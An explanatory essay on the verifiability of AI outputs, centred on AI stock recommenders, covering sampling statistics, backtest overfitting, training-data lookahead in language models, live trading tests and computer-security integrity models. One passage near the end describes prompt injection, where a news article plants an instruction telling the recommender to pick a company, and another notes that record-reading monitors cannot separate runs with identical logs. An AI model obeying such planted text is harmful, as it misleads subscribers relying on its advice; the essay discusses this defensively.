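# Integrity requirements for AI systems whose outputs people cannot easily verify, with trading recommendations as the main case

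## What makes an output hard to verify

An AI system's output is hard to verify when its user cannot establish, with reasonable effort or expense and before acting on it, whether it is correct. AI systems now produce many such outputs, including stock recommendations, retirement plans and proofs in obscure areas of algebra. Users often have to act on them anyway, so they tend to rely on what they can learn about the system itself. This includes its integrity: whether its data, code, parameters and records are the ones somebody approved, and have changed only in authorised ways. How far integrity can help depends on why the output is hard to verify.

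Trading recommendations are the standard example of an output that is hard to verify. A recommendation is advice to buy a particular stock, which is a share in the ownership of a company. The stock's return is its gain or loss over some period, including dividends, as a percentage of the price paid. An index tracks the combined value of a published list of stocks. Investors compare returns against it because anyone can buy the whole list cheaply without advice. A portfolio is everything an investor holds.

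Suppose a subscription service uses an AI system to recommend 10 stocks on the first trading day of each month. A pick counts as right if it returns more than the index over the next 12 months. Suppose also that 55% of the picks are right, although a real subscriber would never know this rate.

On the morning a list of ten recommended stocks arrives, a subscriber can look up their prices, read the companies' accounts, and confirm that the profit figures in the recommender's written rationale match those accounts. She can also notice if one of the companies went bankrupt last week. She cannot find out which of the ten will beat the index, because nobody can. She also cannot tell whether the service is right 55% of the time or 45% of the time, which is what she most needs to know.

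### Five obstacles

Verifying an output means comparing it with the ground truth, which is the fact or outcome that settles whether the output was correct. For a stock pick, the ground truth is a pair of returns that will be known in 12 months. Five separate things can prevent a user from making this comparison, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the information needed to check an output already exists, but finding it takes too much effort. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Deloitte report published by the Australian government contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, which came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Looking up one judgment takes minutes, but few readers will look up every reference in every report. They also can't spot a false reference by reading it because, as Li and colleagues point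 out, a complete-looking bibliography entry reads the same whether or not the paper exists.

They turn this into a small formal result. If two runs of a system leave identical records but differ in the fact being checked, a monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Their proposition is about whether a system has kept to its goal, but the same reasoning applies to stock picks. The log from a month whose ten picks all go on to beat the index could be identical to the log from a month whose picks all fail.

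Delay is different from cost because no amount of spending can reveal next year's prices today. By the time the first ten outcomes come in, the service has issued 120 recommendations, and the subscriber has had to decide about each one. The developers may also have retrained the model by then, so the outcomes would measure the performance of a version no longer in use. Ten outcomes are also too few to judge the system. The verification delay, the time between an output and enough ground truth to judge the system that produced it, is therefore much longer than 12 months.

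Trading recommendations are hard to verify because luck affects their results. Luck can make a sound recommendation lose money, as when a company's factory burns down, or make a bad one profitable. If a service makes ten picks a month and they succeed or fail independently, a service that is right 55% of the time will still get four or fewer right in about 26% of months. One that picks by coin toss and is right half the time will get six or more right in about 38% of months. Telling the two apart takes a far larger sample than one month's results.

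Some outputs remain hard to verify however long people wait, because the decision being tested determines which outcomes anyone sees. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. When a bank's model refuses a loan applicant, for example, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank lends to 700 of them, and 665 repay. The 95% repayment rate describes only those 700, and it would be the same whether none of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid or nearly all of them would have. The bank cannot safely assume that refused applicants would behave like accepted ones with similar paperwork, since a loan officer may have turned some of them down for reasons not recorded on the form. Stock picks largely avoid this problem because a stock that the recommender left out still has a published price, so anyone can work out how it would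 have done.

That calculation assumes that the advice doesn't affect prices, but it may. If thousands of subscribers buy shares in the same small company on the same morning, their orders push the price up. Early buyers see a gain that the recommendation helped to produce, while late buyers pay more than the price on the list, and some of the rise may disappear once everyone sells. A large enough order from a single pension fund can have the same effect. Li and colleagues mention the general problem, that using predictions changes the data that arrive afterwards, and credit it to a 2020 paper on "performative prediction" by Perdomo and colleagues. A backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done on past data, leaves out this effect unless its builder adds an estimate of it.

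### Opacity and difficulty are separate matters

An output that is hard to verify is different from an opaque system, which is one where people cannot see how it reached its output. Suppose the service replaced its AI model with a one-line rule: buy the ten stocks with the lowest price relative to profits. Any subscriber could recompute the list in a spreadsheet and confirm that the service had followed its rule. This matters for integrity, but she would know no more than before about whether the picks will beat the index. Conversely, a neural network that nobody understands might split a 300-digit number into its two prime factors, and anyone with a computer could check the answer by multiplying them.

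Factoring also shows that how hard an output is to produce is no guide to how hard it is to verify. The factors are very hard to find but trivial to check. A list of ten stocks is the reverse, since a child could write one in a minute and it would be just as hard to verify as the recommender's.

### What software testers and economists made of it

Software testers met this problem decades ago, and they call the source of the right answer an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, the testing specialist Cem Kaner recalls first learning that a test compares a program's result with an expected result, which is the oracle. Testers later also used the word for a reference program that generates expected results. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle, or if using the oracle would take an impractical amount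 of effort. People wrote some of these programs to find an answer they did not have, and others produce too much output for anyone to check. Weyuker also included cases where the tester is a bad oracle because they misunderstand what the program should do.

The stock recommender is one of the programs that people write because they lack the answer, but it differs from most of them because the right answer about next year's returns does not exist yet. When a physicist simulates the inside of a star, the right answer already exists, though she does not know it. Testers often work around a missing oracle with consistency checks, which test whether outputs obey a logical relation that must hold whatever the right answer is. These checks can expose some broken recommenders, but they cannot identify a good one.

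In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot establish even after using it. Repairs are the usual example. The owner of a repaired car can tell that it runs but not whether it needed the new part, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

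For someone who buys a handful of stock tips, the service is in practice a credence good. The return does eventually appear, but a subscriber who follows one tip and makes money is much like the owner of the repaired car, who has her result and does not know whether the advice deserved the credit. The service becomes an experience good only for someone who can examine a very long record. The comparison with car repair is imperfect because a mechanic generally knows whether the part was necessary, while the firm behind the recommender may have no better idea than its subscribers whether the picks are any good. In that case, even an honest seller could not tell subscribers what they need to know.

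### The definition on other cases

A programmer who already has automated tests for a function can check an AI model's version in minutes, before using it. The output is easy to verify, but only for the behaviour the tests cover. Li and colleagues grade tasks by "output verifiability". They give a high grade to checks that the code compiles and meets explicit specifications, and a medium grade to sampled tests of its wider behaviour. The grade depends on how much of the standard for correctness a check covers. It does not separately account for delay or noise, which distinguish the next case from the stock pick.

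A weather forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is a difficult case for the definition. The user has to decide about the umbrella today, before she can verify the forecast, so on a strict reading it is as hard to verify as a stock pick. Even a dry day would not show that the forecast was wrong. Yet hardly anyone thinks of weather forecasts as a verification problem, because the verification delay is short. The user can check by looking out of the window, and a new outcome arrives every day. After a year she can collect all the days with a 70% forecast and see whether it rained on about seven in ten of them. In the same year, the stock recommender has produced only its first ten outcomes. Every prediction is hard to verify when it arrives, but for some predictors the user soon has good evidence of how reliable they are.

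An output can be hard to verify when acting on it changes the outcome it predicted. For example, hospitals use AI models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The outcome is known within hours or days, and staff record it anyway. But if doctors give antibiotics after an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, either the alert was false or the treatment prevented it, and the patient's chart may look the same in both cases. An auditor who counted every such patient as a false alarm would penalize the model for correct alerts that led to successful treatment. No hospital would deliberately leave a patient untreated to find out whether an alert was correct. Running the model for a while with its alerts hidden from staff recovers some of the ground truth, but this is ethically troubling because staff don't see warnings that could help patients.

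A ten-year investment plan has almost all the features that make an output hard to verify. A trading recommender that makes 1,200 picks in ten years gives the client many results to check, but the plan gives her only one, which depends heavily on how markets performed in that decade. Because prices are public, she can calculate what a different portfolio would have earned, but not whether a less frightening plan would have kept her from selling everything in a crash.

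### Proofs, fast and slow

Mathematics has no noise, since chance doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, so a proof is hard to verify only when checking it takes a lot of effort. That effort varies enormously with the form of the proof. Mathematicians write most proofs for other specialists, in ordinary prose mixed with symbols. A proof can also be code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

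On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced new results from an unreleased internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch counted 722 preprints on 372 problems (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing each at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service (*OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Infobae reported from the repository that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version (*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

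Somebody has to read the rest. OpenAI had conceded in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that for research-level problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Such review typically takes months or years for a major result, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the manuscripts may take longer to review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

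Errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error, which Retraction Watch says invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, cited by Infobae, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which are more than half. Quick corrections are a good sign about the process, but they don't show how many errors remain in papers that no specialist has yet worked through.

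A Lean certificate greatly reduces what people have to check, but does not eliminate it. The computer confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet done so for these results. A similar problem arose earlier with the same model's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI published in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says the model may have found two proofs.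 The mismatch is therefore probably harmless here, but a reader who took the certificate as a guarantee of the paper was relying on a check nobody had made.

The table compares the cases by delay, noise and the effort of checking. Without the last column, the sepsis alert would look nearly as easy to verify as the weather forecast.

| Case | Cost of checking one output | Delay before the outcome arrives | Noise | Other obstacle |
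|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a test suite | Low | Minutes | Low | Tests cover only part of the intended behaviour |
| Machine-checked proof | Low once the formal version exists | Hours (17 for Navier–Stokes, formalisation included) | None | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
| Informal proof | High: specialists' time | Months or years of review | None | Some papers defeat even expert readers |
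| Weather forecast | Very low | One day | High for one forecast, low over a year | None |
| Sepsis alert | Moderate: a clinician reads the chart | Hours or days | Moderate | Treatment changes the outcome |
| Refused loan | No check exists | Never arrives | Not observable | Missing counterfactual |
| Stock pick (running example) | Very low once the date comes | 12 months | High | Followers' trades can move the price |
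| Ten-year investment plan | Low once the date comes | Ten years | Very high: one result | The client's behaviour under another plan is unknown |

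## How long it takes to judge a trading record

A subscriber to the stock recommender could wait 12 months after each list and then compare the share of picks that beat the index with the 50% expected from coin tosses. How long she needs to judge the recommender this way depends on how often she is willing to be wrong.

She can go wrong by passing a worthless service or by failing a good one. A common choice is to let a coin-tossing service pass 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and to let a service that is really right 55% of the time pass 80% of the time (80% power). On a bell curve these rates correspond to margins of 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. The gap between 55% and 50% has to be wide enough to hold both margins, which shrink as the number of picks, n, grows:

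n = ((1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50))² ≈ 617

The service passes if at least 329 of the 617 picks, a little over 53%, beat the index. At ten picks a month, it takes 62 months to issue them all, and the last list comes due 12 months later, so the verification delay is about six years. A subscriber who ran the same test on the first 120 picks would pass a service with a true success rate of 55% less than a third of the time.

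The delay depends heavily on the size of the edge. A service that was right 60% of the time would need only 153 picks, or 28 months including the wait. At 52% it would need about 3,900 picks, which would take 33 years. A subscriber who watches the results as they arrive may notice a steep decline sooner, but a small edge takes a long time to detect.

### Picks that rise and fall together

The calculation assumes that the 617 outcomes are independent, meaning that the result of one pick gives no information about the others. Real picks are not fully independent. Comparing each stock with the index removes the movement of the whole market, but companies in the same industry still rise and fall together. If seven of January's ten picks are chip makers, one bad year for the chip industry makes most of the list underperform the index.

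If the outcomes on the same list have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of picks by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. A list of ten then provides about as much information as five independent picks, and the time needed to judge the record increases from six years to nearly eleven.

Overlapping periods also make the results of successive lists less independent. January's picks and February's share 11 of their 12 months, so a stock on both lists contributes nearly the same result twice. If every pick were a bet on the same industry, a year of recommendations would amount to one independent outcome, and collecting 617 of them would take 617 years. No real service is that concentrated, but counting 120 picks a year as 120 separate pieces of evidence still overstates the evidence. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), which tests trading programs built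 on language models, avoids this by treating all decisions made on one day as a single cluster and adjusting for the days that overlapping periods share.

### From hits to returns

A hit rate ignores how much each pick gains or loses, so a service can be right 55% of the time and still lose money if its average loss is larger than its average gain. Investors therefore usually judge the returns themselves, and their standard measure is the Sharpe ratio. This is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government note pays) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 4 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 8 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

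A Sharpe ratio calculated from past returns is only an estimate. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) uses the economist Andrew Lo's result that the standard error of an annual ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. One year of data gives a 95% interval almost four units wide, so a measured ratio of 1 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. Wang found a similar width in practice, with a median 95% interval of 3.9 units across 26 runs of AI traders.

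With the same error rates as before, the number of years needed to distinguish a true Sharpe ratio S from zero is:

T = ((1.645 + 0.842) / S)²

This gives about 25 years for a ratio of 0.5, six years for a ratio of 1 and eight months for a ratio of 3. The formula assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next and follow the same bell curve throughout, that the investor chose the strategy before seeing its results, and that the true ratio stays the same. The last assumption is doubtful if the developers retrain the model every year.

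Measuring returns more often barely helps. Switching from monthly to daily returns gives 21 times as many numbers, but the strategy's average gain is smaller relative to the noise in each one, and the two effects cancel out. To test whether the picks beat the index rather than a savings account, a subscriber can use the return above the index in the ratio, and the arithmetic stays the same.

More bets help if they are independent. The annual Sharpe ratio equals the ratio for a single bet multiplied by the square root of the number of bets in a year. If a program makes 1,000 small trades a day, each lasting minutes, and is right 51% of the time with equal gains and losses, telling its accuracy from 50% takes about 15,500 trades, or 16 trading days. Trades made on the same morning are never fully independent, so it would take longer, but it could still take only weeks. Some trading systems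 are therefore quick to verify, but the stock recommender takes longer because it makes few bets and holds each for a year.

### Strategies with rare, large losses

Many strategies have returns that do not follow a bell curve. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects a small premium in most months and loses a lot in a few. Its returns have negative skew, because the large surprises are losses, and fat tails, because extreme months come more often than they would under a bell curve. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, points out that the Sharpe ratio uses only the average and the standard deviation, so it makes such strategies look better than they are.

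The minimum track record length, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, proposed, takes skew and tails into account. It is the number of returns an investor needs before she can reject, at a chosen confidence level, the possibility that the true ratio is below some threshold. For a threshold of zero and 95% confidence:

minimum number of returns = 1 + (1 − skew × S + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × S²) × (1.645 / S)²

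Here S is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, not per year. Kurtosis measures how fat the tails are, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. A fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, measured from monthly returns, needs 35 months of returns if they follow a bell curve and 59 months if they have a skew of −2 and a kurtosis of 10.

Thirty-five months is much shorter than the six years given above for the same ratio because this formula doesn't require a minimum power. It applies to an existing record with an observed ratio of 1. A fund whose true ratio is 1 would have only about an even chance of passing after 35 months, so an investor planning a test should use the longer figure.

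The correction also works only if the losses have already happened. If the insurance seller has gone five years without a crash, the record contains no large loss, so the measured skew looks harmless and the formula does not increase the time required.

### Why a backtest is a poor substitute

Few sellers want to wait six years, so they offer a backtest, which can test a strategy on 30 years of prices in an afternoon. The larger sample doesn't by itself make the result reliable, because the developer can rerun the test with different settings as often as they like and show only the best result.

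Suppose a developer tries 100 worthless strategies on five years of prices. Each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the estimates scatter around zero with a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Bailey and colleagues give the expected ratio of the best of N independent strategies over y years:

expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, e is about 2.718, and γ is about 0.577. For 100 strategies the bracket comes to 2.53, so the best one is expected to show a ratio of about 1.1 over five years. An investor who believed the developer had tried only this strategy would calculate a chance of less than 1% that a worthless strategy could do so well.

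With one year of data, the best of only ten worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. With five years, Bailey and colleagues calculate that 45 independent attempts are enough to produce a ratio of 1, even if every strategy is worthless. Developers usually keep some years of data aside for a final test, but this doesn't fix the problem because they can try many strategies on those years too. Bailey and colleagues describe a stricter approach by Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. This works as long as others can confirm that the strategy came before the results.

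Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction for records that already exist. It replaces the threshold of zero with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach. The calculation has three steps:

1. Count the independent strategies tried, N, and measure how much their Sharpe ratios varied.
2. Calculate the hurdle by multiplying the standard deviation of those ratios by the bracket in the formula above.
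3. Subtract the hurdle from the observed ratio and divide by the standard error, adjusted for skew and fat tails as in the minimum track record length. The bell curve then converts the result into a confidence level.

In the example, the hurdle is 1.13. If the best of the 100 strategies had shown a ratio of 1.5, an ordinary test would give more than 99.9% confidence that it had some merit. Deflation would lower that confidence to about 80%, and the strategy would have needed a ratio of nearly 1.9 to reach 95%.

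The weak point is N, the number of attempts, because the investor has to take the developer's word for it. Bailey and López de Prado complain that almost no published backtest includes this number, according to CAIA, an association of investment professionals. Software can keep this count, and *What survives honest evaluation* (2026) describes a strategy-search system, built on a language model, that records every attempt automatically and deflates each result accordingly. Even then, a developer could run the search several times and delete all but one log. Some sellers also hide that their results come from a backtest, as the investment firm F-Squared did when it advertised simulated results as a real track record.

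### Information from the future

A backtest can also mislead even if the developer tries only one strategy, because it may use information from after the decision date. The choice of stocks can introduce such information. Wang's tests used 56 American companies, picked because they are large today. An equal investment in each returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Nobody could have drawn up that list in January 2020, because it leaves out companies that have shrunk since then.

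A backtest that matches news to prices by date alone can also trade on news before it is published. US markets close at 16:00 in New York, and companies often publish their results a few minutes later, so the backtest will buy at the 16:00 price on news from 16:05. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that bought after good earnings headlines and bet against the stock after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade over 444 trades when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when they were matched by the minute of publication and trades were made at the next opening.

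A careful programmer can fix both errors. Language models introduce an error that is harder to fix, because they learn from text written after the events in the backtest. A model trained in 2023 was trained on text about the pandemic crash of 2020 and the recovery. Giving it only headlines from before the crash doesn't remove what it learned.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much one such model remembers, using a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose training data end in October 2023. They asked it for past economic figures and prices, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its average error for the closing level of the S&P 500 was 0.61% on 8,488 trading days between 1990 and September 2023, and 16.87% on dates after the cutoff. It got the direction of the daily change right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 46% after it.

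Memory was best for the companies that investors discuss most. The average error in recalled month-end share prices from 2014 to 2023 was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. Most tests of AI traders use large American companies, so they tend to use the shares for which contamination is worst.

In a test on US economic growth, the researchers told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, with mixed results. When the instruction was only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model was 98.0% accurate in judging whether growth was above 2.5% in quarters after 2010, about the same as for earlier quarters. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and answered about 69% of the other 13 correctly.

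Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this drop can't show whether the rule worked. A correct forecast could come from skill or from memory, and a wrong one could be a real error or an imitation of the error a forecaster in 2010 would have made. Since every output fits both explanations, no number of outputs can show which is right. This applies only to tasks where knowing the future would change the answer, but some of those tasks aren't forecasts. For example, whether a 2007 article about house prices sounds optimistic depends on whether the reader knows what happened in 2008.

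Hiding names and dates is the other common remedy. The researchers removed companies, numbers, places and dates from executives' opening remarks on quarterly calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple call and in 31% of calls by small companies. From a single headline, it identified even the largest companies only 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. Masking short texts therefore removes much of the problem, though a model that can't name the company may still recognise the period or the industry.

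A model can remember a price without using it in a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, looked for a link between the two in Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave the model a company and a date and asked whether the share price went up or down, or whether the answer was unknown. The combined probability it gave "up" and "down" measures how strongly it recalls the day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares at one point traded about 318% higher after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of more than 99.9% without seeing a headline.

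They then found that the model's reading of news headlines predicted the next day's returns better on days it remembered. On average, a one-step improvement in its reading of a headline went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher, and one standard deviation more recall added another 0.067 points, about a third as much. The extra effect disappeared after the cutoff, as expected if memory caused it. But by then recall was close to zero for almost every company, so there was little variation in recall left to test. The result supports contamination but doesn't show that memory explains all of the model's apparent skill.

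*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly compared performance before and after the model's training cutoff. It tested five published trading agents (programs that let a language model decide what to buy and sell) on GPT-4o, in two half-year periods when the market rose by almost the same amount. The model's training data covered the first period, in 2021, but not the second, in late 2024. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their returns were 50% to 72% lower. Memorisation would produce such a drop, but each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4 over half a year, and the five agents are not five independent tests because they share a model and a market. A more telling result is that 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same when the researchers changed the input news, prices and indicators.

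Newer models also contain information about past stock movements from their training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 means the order matches perfectly.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that checking a trading system's data files won't reveal the bias, because it is in the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A firm could prove that all its price files and code were the approved versions and still have a contaminated backtest.

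Testing only on dates after the cutoff is the clean solution, but it brings back the shortage of data that the backtest was supposed to solve. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) notes that the usable period shrinks with every new model. The cutoff date may also be uncertain. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses 2,226 dated facts to estimate where each model's financial knowledge ends, and compares that estimate with the dates given by the developer and by the model itself.

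### Live tests of AI traders

Several groups have tested language models on markets whose outcomes the models could not have read about. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave 21 models live access to American stocks and to Polymarket, where people bet on events. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports on an arena where agents had traded daily for two months, and criticises an earlier test for including only 24 decisions on each of five stocks. *AI-Trader* (2025) ran six models live on American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and found that most earned poor returns and managed risk badly. *StockBench* (2025) tested models on several months of recent prices that they had not seen in training.

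Wang's study is the most thorough. It tested six models over 217 trading days, from 2 January to 11 November 2026, and over 2020 and 2022 for comparison. Three of the models had training data from 2026, in one case as late as June, so only the part of the period after their training data ended was new to them. The agents could choose new trades after every fifth market close, about 43 times in the 2026 period. They saw only headlines published before each decision and could buy up to ten of the 56 stocks.

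The table applies the Sharpe ratio formula to the tests with a definite length, assuming 252 trading days a year. The last column gives the chance that a very good trader, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, would pass a 5% test of that length.

| Test | Length on unseen data | Comparison | Smallest true Sharpe ratio detectable with 80% power | Chance that a trader with a ratio of 1 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
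| LiveTradeBench | 50 days | 21 models with each other | 5.6 | 12% |
| When Agents Trade | 2 months, trading daily | Agents with each other | 6.1 | 11% |
| Profit Mirage | 6 months | The same agents before the cutoff | 3.5 | 17% |
| Wang, 2026 period | 217 days (about 43 decision dates) for three models, fewer for the other three | Index fund, investment styles and random picks | 2.7 at best | 24% at most |

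None of them was long enough to show a realistic level of skill from returns alone, and neither was *StockBench*, since even eight months is only long enough to show a Sharpe ratio of 3. A leaderboard makes skill even harder to judge, because readers look at whichever model came first. If 21 models with no skill traded independently for 50 days, the best one's expected Sharpe ratio would be about 4.3. Real models often hold the same stocks, which lowers that figure, but luck would still produce a very high ratio at the top of a 50-day ranking.

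The lack of a significant alpha in a short test is also weak evidence that a model has no skill, because a trader with a true ratio of 1 would fail a test of 217 days about three times out of four. Alpha is the part of a return that remains after subtracting what the market and common investment styles earned. None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha, and market and style accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. *From Knowing to Doing*, which hid the identities of Chinese stocks, likewise found that market and style explained most of the agents' returns, and that no model had a clearly positive result from choosing stocks. Running more copies doesn't help much, because they all trade on the same days in the same market. It does average out the randomness in a model's answers, which was considerable (two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average).

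Wang's stronger evidence comes from individual decisions. The study compared each decision with the same trade in a random stock from the same industry on the same day, which removes most of the market's noise. The agents' average rank was 54 out of 100, which was not distinguishable from the 50 expected with no skill. They favoured stocks with good news, but a stock's news score had almost no relation to its returns over the next five days. In trials with two of the models, removing the headlines did not reduce what they earned. These results make a large edge unlikely for these agents but don't rule out a small one. The six models were small or mid-sized, so stronger models might do better.

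GPT-5.6 Luna's training data end in February 2026. A returns test that starts then would have to run until the spring of 2032 to confirm a Sharpe ratio of 1, and OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced the model by that time.

Checking whether an agent follows its instructions takes much less time than judging its trading record. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt that asked for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. The share of the agent's money in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. The agent's orders were enough to show that the rule had worked, so there was no need to wait for market results.

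## What integrity means, and three cases that test the definition

A subscriber who cannot wait six years to judge the picks can still ask whether they come from the system that the service's managers approved. Computer security specialists have dealt with this question since the 1970s under the name of integrity, one of three properties they protect. The other two are confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system works when people need it). If a rival reads the recommender's list before subscribers do, confidentiality has failed. If the list doesn't arrive on the first trading day, availability has failed. If someone replaces one of the ten stocks before the list goes out, integrity has failed, and subscribers are unlikely to notice.

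That may be why integrity gets less attention. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that companies have a strong commercial reason to prevent outages, which immediately cost them revenue. They argue that neither companies nor governments have done enough to protect AI systems against tampering.

### Two models from computer security

Early research on military computers was mostly about secrecy. Its best-known rules stopped people from reading documents above their clearance and from copying secrets into less secret files. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation reversed these rules in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He gave every program and file an integrity level based on how far people can trust it. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data from a level below its own or write data to a level above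 it. This keeps untrustworthy data out of the programs and files people rely on.

Suppose the recommender's firm gives stock-exchange prices and audited accounts a high integrity level, and public web pages a low one. A high-level recommender could read the prices and accounts but not the web pages. Biba also described a looser policy, in which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Under this policy, a language model trained on web pages would have the same low level as those pages, and so would every stock list it produced.

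David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, who worked for the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, thought businesses needed different rules. Their paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) starts from how companies prevent fraud and error in their books. A bookkeeper records a change as a transaction that adjusts two accounts by matching amounts, rather than overwriting a balance, so the books still balance. Clark and Wilson call this a well-formed transaction, meaning a procedure that always leaves valid data valid.

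Companies also practice separation of duties. One employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the supplier, so a thief would need an accomplice. Finally, an auditor occasionally counts the warehouse stock and compares it with the books. Clark and Wilson's equivalent is an integrity verification procedure, which confirms that all the protected data are in a valid state when it runs.

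They turned these practices into nine rules. Five (C1 to C5) cover what people must certify, such as that a procedure does what it should. The other four (E1 to E4) cover what the computer must enforce, such as that only listed users can run the procedure. Rule C5 lets a procedure accept untrusted input, which Biba's strict policy forbids, as long as the procedure either turns the input into valid data or rejects it, whatever the input is.

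A program can check a share price by rejecting negative numbers and comparing the price with the last trade and with a second supplier's price. News articles have no comparable check, because no program can reliably tell whether an article is true or whether somebody wrote it to influence the recommender.

### What has to keep its integrity

The parts of the stock recommender that must stay as approved range from the model's training text to the firm's log of past picks.

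| Part of the system | In the stock recommender | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past prices, company accounts and news | Someone adds invented articles that praise one company |
| Code | The programs that train the model and build the list | A programmer quietly removes the rule that excludes bankrupt companies |
| Parameters | The weights the model learned, and settings that people chose | Someone raises the limit on picks from one industry from three to seven |
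| Live inputs | This month's prices and headlines | A price feed drops a digit, so an expensive stock looks cheap |
| Outputs | The list of ten stocks | An employee swaps one pick before the list goes out |
| Records | The log of past picks, model versions and results | The firm deletes last March's worst picks |

Live inputs are a particular problem for recommenders built on language models, because these models do not reliably separate the text they analyse from the instructions they follow. An article about a chip maker could include a sentence telling the model to recommend the company, and the model might comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that a program outside the model decide which instructions have authority.

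A firm that retrains its model every month cannot approve millions of learned weights one by one, but it can approve the retraining procedure, including its data and the tests the result must pass. The firm can then treat any weights the procedure produces as authorised. The procedure is a well-formed transaction in Clark and Wilson's sense. The definition is harder to apply if the recommender relies on a model that another company hosts. The host is entitled to update its own product and may do so overnight, and the recommender's firm will then be running a system it never approved.

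### What integrity is not

A useless system can have perfect integrity. If the service approved a program that picks stocks by coin toss, and nobody has changed it since, the program has integrity but is only 50% accurate. Tampering can make a system more accurate by luck.

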